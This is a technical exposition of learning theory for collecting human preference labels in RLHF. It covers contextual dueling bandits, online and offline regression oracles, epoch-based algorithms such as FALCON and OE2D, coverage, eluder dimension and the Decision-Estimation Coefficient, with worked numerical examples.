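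With infinite classes, the online guarantee can also require far more labels. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers until the extra length passes some cut-off, which may be any number. If they all apply the same cut-off without error, a few hundred random comparisons are enough to estimate it closely. But if the extra length in each new query falls between the longest people have accepted and the shortest they have rejected, the learner may have to keep guessing indefinitely.

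### Choosing a pair from an online oracle's predictions

In *contextual dueling bandits*, the learner picks two actions in each round and finds out only which one wins. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, reduce this problem to online regression by adapting SquareCB. They assume K possible responses to each prompt, and they describe preferences by margins. The margin M(i, j) is the probability that response i beats response j minus the probability that it loses, so a 73% preference is a margin of 0.46. One round of their algorithm runs as follows:

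1. Receive a prompt and get the oracle's predicted margin M̂(i, j) for every pair of responses.
2. Find sampling probabilities q(1), …, q(K) such that every response i satisfies the inequality below.
3. Draw two responses independently from q, ask a person which is better, and pass the label to the oracle.

The inequality is

sum over j of M̂(i, j) q(j) + 2 / (G q(i)) ≤ 5K / G,

where G is a positive number that controls exploration. The sum is the predicted margin of response i against a random draw from q. Since the other term on the left is positive, no response may have a predicted margin above 5K/G, so q has to be hard to beat. The term 2/(G q(i)) grows as q(i) shrinks, which stops the learner from abandoning any response completely. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that suitable probabilities always exist if G is at least 2K, and a computer can find them by solving a convex problem with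 K unknowns.

For two responses with a predicted preference of 73% and G = 100, the weaker response may have any probability between about 4% and 16%. With G = 1,000, the range is 0.4% to 1.7%.

The proof is short. Let e(i, j) be the true margin minus the predicted one. The true margin of response i against a draw from q is the predicted margin plus the sum of q(j) e(i, j) over j. For any positive c, an error e is at most c e² + 1/(4c). Choosing c = G q(i)/4 shows that the sum of errors is at most

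(G/4) × sum over j of q(i) q(j) e(i, j)² + 1 / (G q(i)).

The learner draws the pair (i, j) with probability q(i) q(j), so the sum is no larger than the oracle's expected squared error on the pair that people compare. The inequality in step 2 has enough slack to cover the last term. Every response's true margin against q is therefore at most 5K/G plus G/4 times that expected error. If the squared errors in the margins add up to at most E over T rounds, the response's total margin is at most 5KT/G + GE/4. Setting G = √(20KT/E) makes this √(5KTE), which is Saha and Krishnamurthy's regret bound when T is at least 4KE.

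This bounds what they call best-response regret. Imagine an opponent who knows the true preference probabilities and the learner's q, but not which responses the learner will draw. In each round the opponent picks the response with the largest expected margin against the learner's draws, and the regret is the sum of these margins. An average margin of 0.1 means that even this opponent's choice would win only 55% of comparisons. The opponent must not see the draws because preferences may form a cycle. If each of three responses always beats the next one in a circle, any single response loses to another, but a uniformly random choice has an expected margin of zero against each of them.

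Under the Bradley–Terry model, preferences have no cycles, and the opponent always picks the response with the highest reward. A response whose reward is lower by u then adds a margin of 2σ(u) − 1, which is 0.46 for u = 1 and 0.99 for u = 5. If R_max is 5, the reward lost is at most about 5.1 times the margin, so multiplying the bound on best-response regret by about five gives a bound on the regret in reward. Dividing by the slope of the logistic function would instead give a factor of 150. Because of saturation, telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 8 still takes many labels, but the learner can avoid the worse response without knowing which of the two the gap is.

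The number of responses matters more. A language model can write an enormous number of them, but the reduction still applies if the model first writes a shortlist, which then counts as part of the context. The learner is then compared only with the best response on the list. Suppose each list has 16 responses, there are a million candidate functions, and the oracle uses exponential weights. An error in a margin is twice the error in a probability, so E is four times 6.9, or 27.6. Reducing the average margin to 0.1 takes at most about 220,000 rounds, or about 28,000 with two responses per list. Some of those rounds need no human label, because comparing a response with itself gives no information. If the weaker of two responses has a probability of 10%, both draws give the same response 82% of the time.

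For finite classes, the bound is of order √(KT log N). Saha and Krishnamurthy also get √(dKT log(T/d)) when the margin is linear in d known features. The √T growth is the best possible in general, but without contexts the dependence on K is worse than necessary.

All of this requires realizability. For ordinary contextual bandits, *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives SquareCB's regret when the class is only approximately right. An error of size ε in the class adds a term of order ε√K × T, so the regret per round stops improving at about ε√K. Some contextual bandit algorithms don't need realizability, but Saha and Krishnamurthy argue that the techniques these algorithms use don't transfer to comparisons. Those techniques estimate the regret of every policy, and doing so from preference labels would itself incur large regret.

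### Building online estimates from offline ones

Offline fitting is easier and every machine-learning library supports it, so an automatic way to turn offline fits into online estimates would be convenient. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (Foster, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. In its setting, the learner sees the past inputs and an offline oracle's successive fits, but never the labels. A learner who had the labels could run exponential weights instead. The restriction is still worth studying because most oracle-based decision rules use the data only through fitted models.

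The offline oracle guarantees that the latest fit's squared errors on all past inputs add up to at most b, even if earlier results influenced the choice of inputs. For maximum likelihood over a finite class, b is of order log(N/delta).

The first result is that conversion is possible, but it multiplies the error by a factor of about log N. After each new fit, the learner discards every function in the class that disagrees too much with any fit so far on the inputs used for that fit. It then predicts with a function chosen at random from those that remain. Each remaining function has a total error of at most order b on past inputs. Further errors lead to more functions being discarded, and the fractions of remaining functions discarded in each round add up to at most log N. The total online error is therefore of order (b + 1) log N. With a million functions and delta = 0.05, b is about 17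 and the product is about 250, so the conversion multiplies the error by roughly 15. No method can avoid this factor in the worst case, because an oracle can meet its guarantee and still provide no information about an input until that input has appeared about b times.

The learner in this method remembers past inputs, because the conversion fails if it uses only the latest fit. An example adapted from the proof shows why. There are 1,000 prompts, each with a short and a long answer. People prefer the short answer on every prompt except one, and the class contains one function for each possible exception. Suppose the oracle's fit is right about every prompt that people have labelled, so its error on past data is zero, but predicts "long" for all the others. When the fit predicts "long" for a new arrival, the learner cannot tell whether people preferred the long answer there or haven't labelled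 that prompt yet. If it follows the fit, it can make 999 mistakes, one on each ordinary prompt. If it predicts "short" instead, it can be wrong in every round, because the exceptional prompt may keep coming up. A learner that remembers which prompts have appeared can follow the fit on those and predict "short" on the rest, making at most one mistake.

Foster and colleagues prove that every rule based on the latest fit can make a number of errors proportional to N in such a problem, even though log N is only 6.9 here. Remembering all the earlier fits without the inputs doesn't help. The fit in the example lies outside the class because it predicts many exceptions at once. Foster and colleagues also prove a similar result for fits inside the class, under extra restrictions on the learner.

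The example depends on someone choosing the order of the prompts. When a contextual bandit's contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the latest fit works unchanged, with a total error of order √(KTb log T) + K. For comparisons, each pair counts as one action, so K is the number of possible pairs. The error per round then shrinks roughly like 1/√T instead of 1/T. Using these fits in SquareCB gives regret of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithms, so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when regret is of order √T. For numerical rewards, Simchi-Levi and Xu recover the √T rate from an offline oracle by analysing the sampling rule directly and refitting in epochs.

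Computation is a separate obstacle, because the method that discards functions has to check all N of them. Foster and colleagues show that for some classes no efficient conversion exists if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography relies on them. In these classes, the offline oracle makes no errors on past data, yet every efficient conversion is wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average.

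Conditional density estimation, where the fit predicts the whole distribution of the outcome instead of a single value, is an exception. An accurate fit can generate artificial labels that closely resemble real ones. The learner averages several successive fits, draws artificial labels from the average, and gives them to an ordinary online algorithm. This takes only polynomially more computing time than running the online algorithm on real labels, but the error is larger. It grows like √T even when the online algorithm's own error grows only like log T.

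Preference labels fit this exception because a label has only two values, so p̂ gives its full distribution. The theorem also requires a limit on the ratio between the probabilities that two functions in the class assign to the same label. With Bradley–Terry rewards, this ratio is at most exp(R_max), and the error bound depends on its logarithm, so R_max enters the bound only linearly. But the method needs an existing efficient online algorithm for the class, so it does not produce one for neural networks.

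### Which oracle does reward-model training resemble?

Ordinary reward-model training resembles an offline oracle, since the developer fits a batch of comparisons by maximum likelihood and gets one function. In offline RLHF, where the pairs are independent draws, the resemblance is close if realizability holds and the optimiser comes close to the highest likelihood in the class. The second condition is easy to meet if only a linear final layer learns from the labels, because the fitting problem is then convex. If every layer of the network learns, that condition has to be assumed.

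The size of the error is also hard to check. Squared error on held-out labels is the sum of label noise and the model's error, and the noise is much larger. At a preference probability of 73%, the noise contributes 0.197, while an error of 0.05 in the predicted probability adds 0.0025. We can use held-out data to tell which of two reward models predicts better, since the noise is the same for both, but not how far either is from the truth unless several people label the same pairs. The held-out accuracy of about 70% that Li and colleagues reported for their one-pass method could come from a nearly perfect model on pairs with reward gaps of about 0.85, or from a much worse model on easier pairs.

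In the online loop, the developer usually pools comparisons from many policies. The remaining guarantee covers only past pairs, but the developer relies on the latest fit for new ones, so the conversion can fail. The example with 1,000 prompts is ruled out because the loop draws its prompts from a fixed distribution, but the number of possible responses is too large for a bound that grows with K to be useful. For a broader class of problems, Foster and colleagues replace K with a coverability coefficient, which is small if a single distribution gives reasonable probability to everything that any of the learner's policies might do. Applying their result to a language model means assuming that this coefficient is small.

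Training that takes one gradient step on each new label and then discards the label looks more like an online oracle. When the predicted margin is linear in known features, online gradient descent has a proven total error of order √T, and Saha and Krishnamurthy's reduction turns this into regret of order √K × T^(3/4). For a deep network, the online guarantee is again an assumption. To rely only on an offline oracle, a developer can instead keep the policy fixed while people label a batch, so that the pairs in the batch are independent draws from one distribution, as the offline guarantee requires.

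## Why collect preferences in epochs?

An epoch is a stretch of rounds in which the learner keeps the fitted model and the rule for choosing responses unchanged. The rule may depend on every earlier label, but the learner sets it before the epoch's first prompt arrives. Each round draws a prompt from the same distribution and applies the same rule to get one observation, so the observations are independent draws from a single distribution. An offline regression oracle can therefore fit them with its usual guarantee, and the learner uses the fit to set the rule for the next epoch.

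In the earlier example, the learner compares two equally good responses, A and B, a second time only if A wins the first comparison, so A's recorded win rate averages 37.5%. If the second comparison belongs to a new epoch and the learner uses only that epoch's labels, A's win rate averages 50% whenever the comparison takes place, because the first label affects whether the second comparison happens but not its result.

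Epochs also suit human annotators. As Simchi-Levi and Xu point out, the learner needs no feedback until an epoch ends, so a team can label the whole batch in parallel, which an online oracle does not allow.

The independence requires prompts from a fixed distribution, but users' questions may change over a long collection. Qin and Zhang extend their guarantee to mild changes. If the probability of a prompt always stays within a factor of A of its probability under some base distribution, their regret bound grows by a factor of A^(3/2), which is about 2.8 for A = 2.

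A harder problem is that the guarantee for each fit covers only the kinds of responses the last epoch's rule tended to choose, and the next epoch's rule may favour others. The rule therefore has to keep choosing responses that currently look worse as well.

### The FALCON algorithm

Simchi-Levi and Xu solved this problem for numerical rewards in 2020 with an algorithm called FALCON. Before that, the leading algorithm with an offline regression oracle did well in experiments but could, in the worst case, lose reward in proportion to T. FALCON fits by least squares to all earlier data. A variant, FALCON+, accepts any offline oracle and uses only the data from the previous epoch. With K possible responses to each prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, epoch m of FALCON+ runs as follows:

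1. Fit a reward model r̂ to the data from epoch m − 1. In the first epoch there are no data, so every response gets an estimate of zero.
2. Set the exploration parameter γ_m = ½ √(K / E_off(n, δ_m)), where n is the number of rounds in epoch m − 1 and δ_m is this epoch's share of delta. In the first epoch, γ is 1.
3. For each new prompt x, find the response ŷ with the highest estimated reward. Give every other response y the probability below, and give ŷ whatever probability remains.
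4. Draw one response, observe its reward, and repeat step 3 until the epoch ends.

The formula in step 3 is

p(y | x) = 1 / (K + γ_m × (r̂(x, ŷ) − r̂(x, y))).

This is inverse gap weighting, which Abe and Long introduced in 1999. SquareCB also uses it, with a constant γ. A response that looks almost as good as the best gets a probability near 1/K, and this probability falls as the estimated gap or γ grows.

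Suppose three responses A, B and C have estimated rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. With γ = 12, B has a probability of 1 / (3 + 12 × 0.1) = 23.8%, C has 1 / (3 + 12 × 0.5) = 11.1%, and A has the remaining 65.1%. The table shows how these probabilities would change over the epochs if the estimates stayed the same. It uses E_off = log(N/δ_m)/n, a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and epochs that double in length.

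| Epoch | Observations in the previous epoch | γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 3 | 47.5% | 30.3% | 22.2% |
| 14 | 4,096 | 12 | 65.1% | 23.8% | 11.1% |
| 17 | 32,768 | 33 | 79.0% | 15.9% | 5.1% |

Qin and Zhang's OE2D (Offline Estimation to Decisions), from 2026, keeps the epochs but replaces the formula with an optimisation problem. For each prompt, the learner picks the probabilities p that minimise the largest value, over all alternative policies λ, of

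estimated reward of λ − estimated reward of p + Coverage(p, λ) / γ_m.

The coverage term is large when data collected with p could leave a large error in the average reward of λ. The Decision-Offline Estimation Coefficient (DOEC) is the smallest value that any p achieves, and it measures how hard the problem is for a learner with an offline oracle.

For K unrelated responses, Qin and Zhang bound the coverage term by the average of 1/p(y) over the responses that λ produces. The solution then gives every response, including the best one, the probability 1 / (c + γ × gap), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with γ = 12, c is 1.84 and the probabilities are 54.3%, 32.9% and 12.8%, so this version explores slightly more than FALCON. The general form's advantage is that it can exploit similarities between responses. When rewards are linear in d known features, the regret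 bound contains d instead of K.

### Dividing delta among the epochs

The regret bound holds only if every fit is accurate. If each of 16 fits has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 80%. If the number of fits is known in advance, each can have an equal share of the allowed failure probability delta. Otherwise, the shares must add up to at most delta no matter how many fits there are.

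Qin and Zhang allow epoch m a failure probability of δ_m = delta / (m(m + 1)), so the first epoch gets half of delta, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Since 1/(m(m + 1)) = 1/m − 1/(m + 1), the first M shares add up to delta × (1 − 1/(M + 1)). Simchi-Levi and Xu use delta / (2m²), and their shares add up to less than 0.83 delta. Both totals are below delta, so by the union bound all the fits are simultaneously accurate with probability at least 1 − delta.

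Later epochs get small shares of delta, but the bound depends on these shares only logarithmically. With a million candidates and delta = 0.05, using Qin and Zhang's share for epoch 17 in place of the full delta raises log(N/delta) from 16.8 to 22.5, so the same accuracy takes 34% more labels.

### Why the previous epoch's data are enough

For any policy π that picks one response for each prompt, let V be the average of 1/p over the responses that π picks, where p is the sampling rule of the previous epoch. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new fit's error in estimating π's average reward is at most √(V × E_off).

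Inverse gap weighting keeps V under control, because 1/p(y) is at most K plus γ times the estimated gap of y. If R̂ is the amount by which π fell short of the best policy according to the previous fit, then V is at most K + γ_{m−1} × R̂. Substituting the value of γ_m from step 2, and assuming that γ does not decrease, shows that the error is at most

K / (2γ_m) + R̂ / 4.

A policy that looked as good as the best gets an accurate estimate. The estimate for a policy that seemed to fall short by 0.4 may have an additional error of 0.1, which is too small to hide most of that shortfall. Simchi-Levi and Xu use induction over epochs to show that estimated and true shortfalls stay within a constant factor of each other, apart from a term of order K/γ.

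Sampling also loses little reward. For each response other than ŷ, the estimated gap times the probability of sampling it is less than 1/γ_m, so exploration loses at most (K − 1)/γ_m in estimated reward per round. The regret per round in epoch m is therefore of order K/γ_m, or √(K × E_off).

### Seventeen epochs or five

The simplest schedule ends epoch m at round 2^m, so the learner doesn't need to know T. For T = 100,000, this gives 17 epochs, the last of which stops early. There are 16 fits because the first epoch has no data to fit.

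If the learner knows T, it can end epoch m at round 2T^(1 − 1/2^m), rounded down. The exponents are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. For T = 100,000, the epochs end at rounds 632, 11,246, 47,427, 97,393 and 100,000, so there are five epochs and four fits. The number of epochs grows like log log T, so five are still enough for four billion rounds.

Under the finite-class rate, E_off is log(N/delta) divided by the number of observations, so the regret of epoch m, which has length n_m, is of order √(K log(N/delta)) × n_m / √n_{m−1}. The table compares the schedules by summing n_m / √n_{m−1} over all epochs after the first, ignoring the small changes in delta. The last column assumes that each fit uses all earlier observations, so the total number of earlier rounds replaces n_{m−1}.

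| Schedule for T = 100,000 | Fits | Sum, previous epoch only | Sum, all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit after every round | 99,999 | – | 631 |
| Doubling epochs | 16 | 1,059 | 749 |
| Five epochs | 4 | 1,048 | 1,001 |

Fitting the model 16 times instead of 99,999 raises the regret bound by only 19% if the learner keeps its data. When the learner refits each time its data doubles, the current model has always been fitted to at least half of the observations so far, so its typical error is at most √2 times that of an up-to-date model.

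With five epochs, the model can be much further out of date. Just before round 11,246, the learner still relies on a fit to 632 observations, and its typical error is about four times as large as it would be if the model were refit on all the observations so far. But that epoch covers only about a tenth of all rounds. The schedule uses longer epochs when the model is better, so that each epoch contributes at most √(2T), or 447, to the sum.

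*Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024) computes both sums for decisions that take several steps. The terms of the doubling schedule grow geometrically, so the last few dominate and the total is of order √T. The shorter schedule has log log T terms of order √T each, so its total is of order √T log log T. Simchi-Levi and Xu warn that with so few fits, a constant γ can give worse than optimal regret, so the learner also has to raise γ from epoch to epoch.

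*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) also uses doubling epochs with numerical feedback, but has a different sampling rule. In each round, the learner draws a random whole number k between zero and the epoch's length minus one, then samples a response with probability proportional to exp(−η × k × estimated loss), where η is a small step size. Each value of k corresponds to a KL-regularised policy with a uniform reference policy. A larger k means a weaker penalty, which shifts sampling from exploration towards responses with low estimated loss. The regret bound is of the same order as FALCON's, up to logarithmic factors.

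Attias and colleagues tested this rule and several others on 100 classification datasets, with between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds and 9 to 16 policy updates per run. They found the rule competitive with the established algorithms. But every algorithm followed the same doubling schedule, so the experiments do not measure how much reward the algorithms lost by updating infrequently.

### What the learner loses by discarding old labels

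FALCON+ discards each batch after one fit because pooling several epochs would mix distributions that depend on one another. Under doubling, the previous epoch holds about half of all earlier observations, so discarding the rest raises the sum in the table by a factor of √2. With five epochs the increase is only 5%, because the previous epoch holds all of the earlier observations when the second epoch begins, 94% at the start of the third and 76% at the start of the fourth.

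The loss can be larger for a developer who wants an accurate reward model at the end. After 100,000 rounds of the doubling schedule, the last epoch has 34,464 labels. The bound on squared error for a model fitted only to those labels is 2.9 times the bound for a model fitted to all 100,000. Under the five-epoch schedule, the last epoch has only 2,607 labels, and the bound is 38 times as large.

Throwing away most of the labels is hard to justify when people supply them. It is also unnecessary if the oracle is maximum likelihood over a finite class, because the supermartingale argument bounds the error on pooled data even when earlier labels influenced the choice of pairs. FALCON also pools its data, and its regret is of order √(KT log(N log T / delta)) under the doubling schedule. Simchi-Levi and Xu say that FALCON+ uses only the latest batch for purely technical reasons.

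Discarding data has one advantage, which is privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result, and the limit usually weakens as more fits use the same data. Attias and colleagues use each record in only one fit. If each fit is differentially private, the whole sequence of published models and policies has the same level of privacy as a single fit, however many epochs there are.

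### When the feedback is a comparison

FALCON and OE2D learn from a numerical reward for one response, whereas a preference query compares two responses and gives information only about the difference between their rewards.

One way to adapt FALCON is to draw the first response by inverse gap weighting and the second from a fixed policy, such as the reference policy. The label is then a reward of 1 or 0 for the first response, and its average is that response's win rate against the fixed policy. A response with a higher underlying reward always has a higher win rate, so the best response stays the same. FALCON's theorem applies without change if the function class contains the true win-rate function.

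A weak opponent makes this approach inefficient. If two responses have rewards 4 and 5 higher than the opponent's, they win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, and telling these rates apart takes a great many labels. In a direct comparison, people would pick the better of the two 73% of the time. Half of the responses people read also come from the fixed policy, however good the learner becomes.

The learner can instead draw both responses from the changing rule, but then it rarely compares some pairs. With the probabilities for epoch 17 in the first table, it compares B with C in only 1.6% of queries, so an oracle that is accurate on average over the sampled pairs may still be wrong about that pair. The rule has to cover pairs well enough to estimate differences.

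Saha and Krishnamurthy avoided the issue by using an online oracle. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, show that an offline oracle is enough. They measure best-response regret, which is the opponent's margin averaged over the two responses the learner draws. In their example with five responses, the best response beats the second 53% of the time and the third 54% of the time, so its margins are 0.06 and 0.08. A learner that compares the second with the third therefore has a regret of 0.07 in that round.

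For K responses and preferences that may form cycles, the version titled *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* gives a regret bound of order K√T, up to logarithms. Saha and Krishnamurthy's bound with the online oracle grows as √(KT), so with 16 responses the offline bound is about four times as large as the online one. FALCON's bound would also grow as K√T if each of the K² pairs were treated as a separate action. For continuous sets of responses, Saha and Schapire's bound is of order √(dT), where d is the dimension of the problem.

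Qin and Zhang credit Saha and Schapire with finding sampling distributions for comparisons that combine low estimated regret with good coverage, the two properties FALCON's proof uses. However, the results above on needing only log T or log log T fits are theorems about numerical rewards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends them to decisions with H steps, where the number of fits grows like H log log T, but its results are also about numerical rewards. Qin and Zhang hope to extend OE2D to other settings, including RLHF.

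A language model that writes freely also lacks the safeguard that inverse gap weighting provides. On a shortlist with rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps a probability of at least 1/(K + γ), so data from one epoch always provide some information about the responses that the next epoch favours. For a single batch of comparisons, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient. The paper cites an RLHF run in which responses were on average more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely under the trained policy as under the initial one, and concludes that the coefficient is probably enormous in practice.

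That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the coefficient depends on the reward model's errors, not directly on the probabilities. If the model generalises well, comparisons of one response also reduce its error on similar ones. But the epoch proofs don't guarantee this for a language model. A developer who alternates between collecting a batch and retraining, as in the periodic RLHF of Asghari and colleagues, gets the independence within each batch but has to assume the coverage between batches.

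## How does drift in data collection depend on the difficulty of the decision problem?

Data-collection drift is the change in the compared pairs as the policy changes. Because of this drift, a reward model can be accurate on all the pairs the last policy produced and wrong about the pairs the next one produces. The amount an error can grow in one change of policy depends on the two policies, while the number of times this can happen during training depends on the class of possible reward functions. Some classes allow it to happen far more often than others.

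### Coverage between two policies

The coverage of a new policy by an old one is the largest possible value, over all the errors that the reward class allows, of

mean squared error on the new policy's pairs / mean squared error on the old policy's pairs.

Suppose the only responses are A and B, and the old policy produces A 99% of the time. If the learner draws both responses from this policy, they differ in 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98% of queries, and the remaining queries compare a response with itself. If a reward model's estimate of the reward gap between A and B is off by e, its mean squared error is 0.0198e². Under a new policy that produces A and B equally often, half the pairs differ and the mean squared error is 0.5e², about 25 times as large. A mean squared error of only 0.01 under the old policy is therefore compatible with an error of 0.71 in the gap.

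If the new policy writes B 99% of the time, the ratio returns to 1, because the two draws rarely differ. But a developer who switches from always writing A to always writing B relies on the reward gap between A and B, and the squared error in that gap is 51 times the mean under the old policy. Qin and Zhang, who work with numerical rewards, therefore put the squared error in the new policy's average reward in the numerator, and they add a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio finite.

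Coverage depends on the reward class as well as on the probabilities. In the earlier example, where 1,000 pairs differed only in length and the next pair differed only in tone, the ratio is infinite if the reward is linear in both features. If the old pairs instead have a hundredth as much variance in tone as in length, and the new pairs vary equally in both, the ratio is 100 when the features are uncorrelated. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. A language model can change nearly all of its wording without much harm if its new responses differ from one another in ways that people have already compared.

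### How often can a new pair surprise the learner?

Even if each change of policy does limited damage, the policy might keep finding features that nobody has compared. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, limits how often this can happen. Fix an error size α, and line up pairs z₁, z₂, …, z_d so that at every position t some function f in the class satisfies both

|f(z_t) − p*(z_t)| > α and sum over i < t of (f(z_i) − p*(z_i))² ≤ α².

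f nearly matches the true preference probabilities on all the earlier pairs but is still wrong about the next one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such list of pairs, at this α or any larger one.

This combines directly with the likelihood bound for adaptively chosen pairs, which, with probability at least 1 − delta, limits the current fit's total squared error on past pairs to 2 log(N/delta). A lemma that Foster and Rakhlin prove then implies that the fit is wrong by more than α about the next pair in at most

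(2 log(N/delta) / α² + 1) × eluder dimension

rounds. The proof counts groups of past pairs. Say that a group settles a new pair if every function with a total squared error of at most α² on the group is within α of the truth on the new pair. A fit that is wrong by more than α about a new pair must have an error above α² on every group that settles it, so at most 2 log(N/delta)/α² separate groups can settle it. But no list of surprises can be longer than the eluder dimension. After m surprises, one of the surprising pairs must therefore have about m divided by the eluder dimension separate groups that settle it, which limits m.

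With a million candidate functions, delta = 0.05 and an eluder dimension of 10, the error in the preference probability can exceed 0.1 in at most about 34,000 rounds, however long training lasts.

For rewards that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/α). Passing the rewards through the logistic function can multiply this bound by the square of the ratio between the function's steepest and flattest slopes. This factor is 1.6 for R_max = 1 and about 1,400 for R_max = 5. Foster and Rakhlin report that the dimension can grow exponentially in the number of inputs even for a neural network with a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative.

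A small class of reward functions can also have a large eluder dimension. Suppose there are a million responses, and one has a reward of 1 while the rest have a reward of 1/2. Any of them could be the good one, so there are a million candidate functions and log N is only 13.8. But trying a wrong response rules out only one candidate, so finding the good one takes on the order of a million tries.

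The eluder dimension can be far too pessimistic a measure of difficulty, though, because it assumes the worst possible order of pairs even when the learner has some control over the order. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem with 1,024 ordinary responses and 10 extra ones. The extra responses are never the best, but their rewards encode the number of the best response in binary. A learner who tries each of the ten a few times can identify the best response with a total regret of about 50, constants aside. An optimistic learner, which picks the response whose reward could be highest given the data so far, never tries them. Over 100,000 rounds its regret is of order √(1,024 × 100,000), or about 10,000.

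A learner that is rarely surprised by labels can still make bad decisions. If it always compares the same two mediocre responses, it soon predicts every label well, but its decisions never improve.

### The Decision-Estimation Coefficient

The Decision-Estimation Coefficient (DEC) addresses both problems by weighing the reward a learner loses against the errors it exposes. It is easiest to explain with numerical rewards between 0 and 1. The learner has an estimate f̂ of the reward function and chooses a distribution p over responses. An opponent then chooses the true reward function f from the class. Writing y_f for the best response under f, the DEC is

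DEC(γ) = max over f̂ of min over p of max over f of the average, for y drawn from p, of [ f(y_f) − f(y) − γ (f(y) − f̂(y))² ].

The first two terms in the brackets are the regret. The last term offsets this regret when the chosen response reveals errors in f̂, and γ sets the size of the offset.

When response A's estimated reward is 0.1 higher than response B's and γ = 100, the best distribution gives B a probability of 2.4%. The opponent's best reply is to make B's true reward 0.105 higher than A's. The learner then loses an average of 0.1026 in reward, because it nearly always picks A. But the 2.4% of rounds in which it picks B expose a large estimation error, which earns a credit of 0.1001. The difference is 0.0025, and no opponent can make it larger. For K unrelated responses, Foster and Rakhlin show that inverse gap weighting, with a suitable normalising constant, is exactly optimal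 and that the DEC equals (K − 1)/(4γ).

A regret bound follows in a few lines. In round t, let M_t be the average squared error of the current estimate over the responses the learner might draw. Split the regret into two parts:

regret in round t = (regret in round t − γ M_t) + γ M_t.

The part in brackets is at most DEC(γ), because the learner chose the distribution that minimises its largest possible value, and the true reward function is one of those the opponent could have picked. Adding up T rounds gives

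total regret ≤ T × DEC(γ) + γ × (M₁ + … + M_T).

The sum on the right is the total error of the online regression oracle. A larger γ lowers the first term and raises the second. If the DEC is proportional to 1/γ, the best γ makes the two terms equal.

With 10 responses, 100,000 rounds and an oracle whose total error is log N = 17, the first term is 100,000 × 9/(4γ), or 225,000/γ, and the second is 17γ. The bound is about 22,700 with γ = 10 and about 17,200 with γ = 1,000. It is smallest at γ = 115, where both terms are about 1,960 and the bound is 3,900. The usual shorthand √(KT log N), which ignores constants, gives 4,100. Either figure amounts to a loss of about 0.04 in reward per round. Cutting that to 0.01 would take about 1.5 million rounds, since the loss per round falls as 1/√T.

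In this calculation, the 17 measures how hard the reward function is to estimate, and the 9/(4γ) measures how hard it is to turn estimates into good decisions. M_t includes the effect of drift, since an online oracle has to predict well on whatever the learner chooses next. Foster and Rakhlin also show that a version of the DEC gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, so a large DEC means the problem itself is hard, whatever method is used.

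### What changes for a learner that refits rarely?

A learner with an offline oracle can't use this argument, because the oracle limits the error on the previous epoch's responses, while M_t is the error on the current epoch's. The Decision-Offline Estimation Coefficient (DOEC) from the previous section avoids this problem by replacing the credit with a penalty for poor coverage, Coverage(p, λ)/γ, which is added to the estimated reward lost by choosing p over an alternative policy λ. The coefficient is at most K/γ for K unrelated responses and d/γ for rewards that are linear in d features. When a logistic function is applied to a linear reward, the bound again contains the squared ratio of slopes.

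If a sampling rule achieves the value V, then every policy λ satisfies

Coverage(p, λ) ≤ γV + γ × (estimated shortfall of λ from the best policy).

With 10 responses and γ = 115, a policy that currently looks as good as the best has a coverage of at most 10, and one that looks worse by 0.2 has a coverage of at most 33. As with FALCON, the policies that look best now, and so are most likely to come next, get the best coverage. So if the learner explores by such a rule, the difficulty of the decision problem sets a limit on the harm from one epoch's drift.

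Qin and Zhang prove that any sampling rule that certifies a DOEC of at most V also certifies a DEC of at most V + 1/γ, plus a term from the small constant in the coverage. To see why, let M be the mean squared error of f̂ under p. The true regret of p equals its estimated regret, plus the error in the estimated reward of the best policy λ, minus the same error for p. By the definition of coverage, the error for λ is at most √(Coverage × M), and so at most Coverage/γ + γM/4. The error for p is at most √M, and so at most 3γM/4 + 1/(3γ). The terms containing M add up to γM, which the DEC subtracts, and what remains is at most V + 1/(3γ).

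A rule designed for infrequent refits therefore also works for a learner that updates after every label. With 10 unrelated responses, the extra 1/γ raises the 10/γ bound by only 10%.

Nobody has proved the reverse, that a small DEC implies a small DOEC, and Qin and Zhang leave open whether a large DOEC makes a problem hard for every learner. For one problem with revealing responses, they bound the DOEC by a quantity of order √(k/γ) + k/γ, where k sets the problem's size. A measure based on the worst possible sequence, like the eluder dimension, grows as 2^k. The DOEC bound gives regret of order T^(2/3), which is worse than √T but still useful when the worst-case measure gives no bound.

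### When nobody observes the reward

The eluder argument applies to any function fitted to labels on pairs, so it still holds even though a preference query never reveals a reward. The DEC argument also carries over if we have the learner choose a pair in each round and define the credit as the squared error in the predicted preference. We can split the regret as before, because that step doesn't require the observation to be a reward.

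The coefficient does change when the learner observes preferences instead of rewards. Saha and Krishnamurthy's rule from the section on regression oracles keeps every response's true margin against the learner's draws below 5K/G plus G/4 times the expected squared error. Setting γ = G/4 therefore bounds a preference version of the DEC by 5K/(4γ). This bound is roughly five times the exact value for observed rewards, but it is in units of margin, and converting a margin into a reward also introduces R_max.

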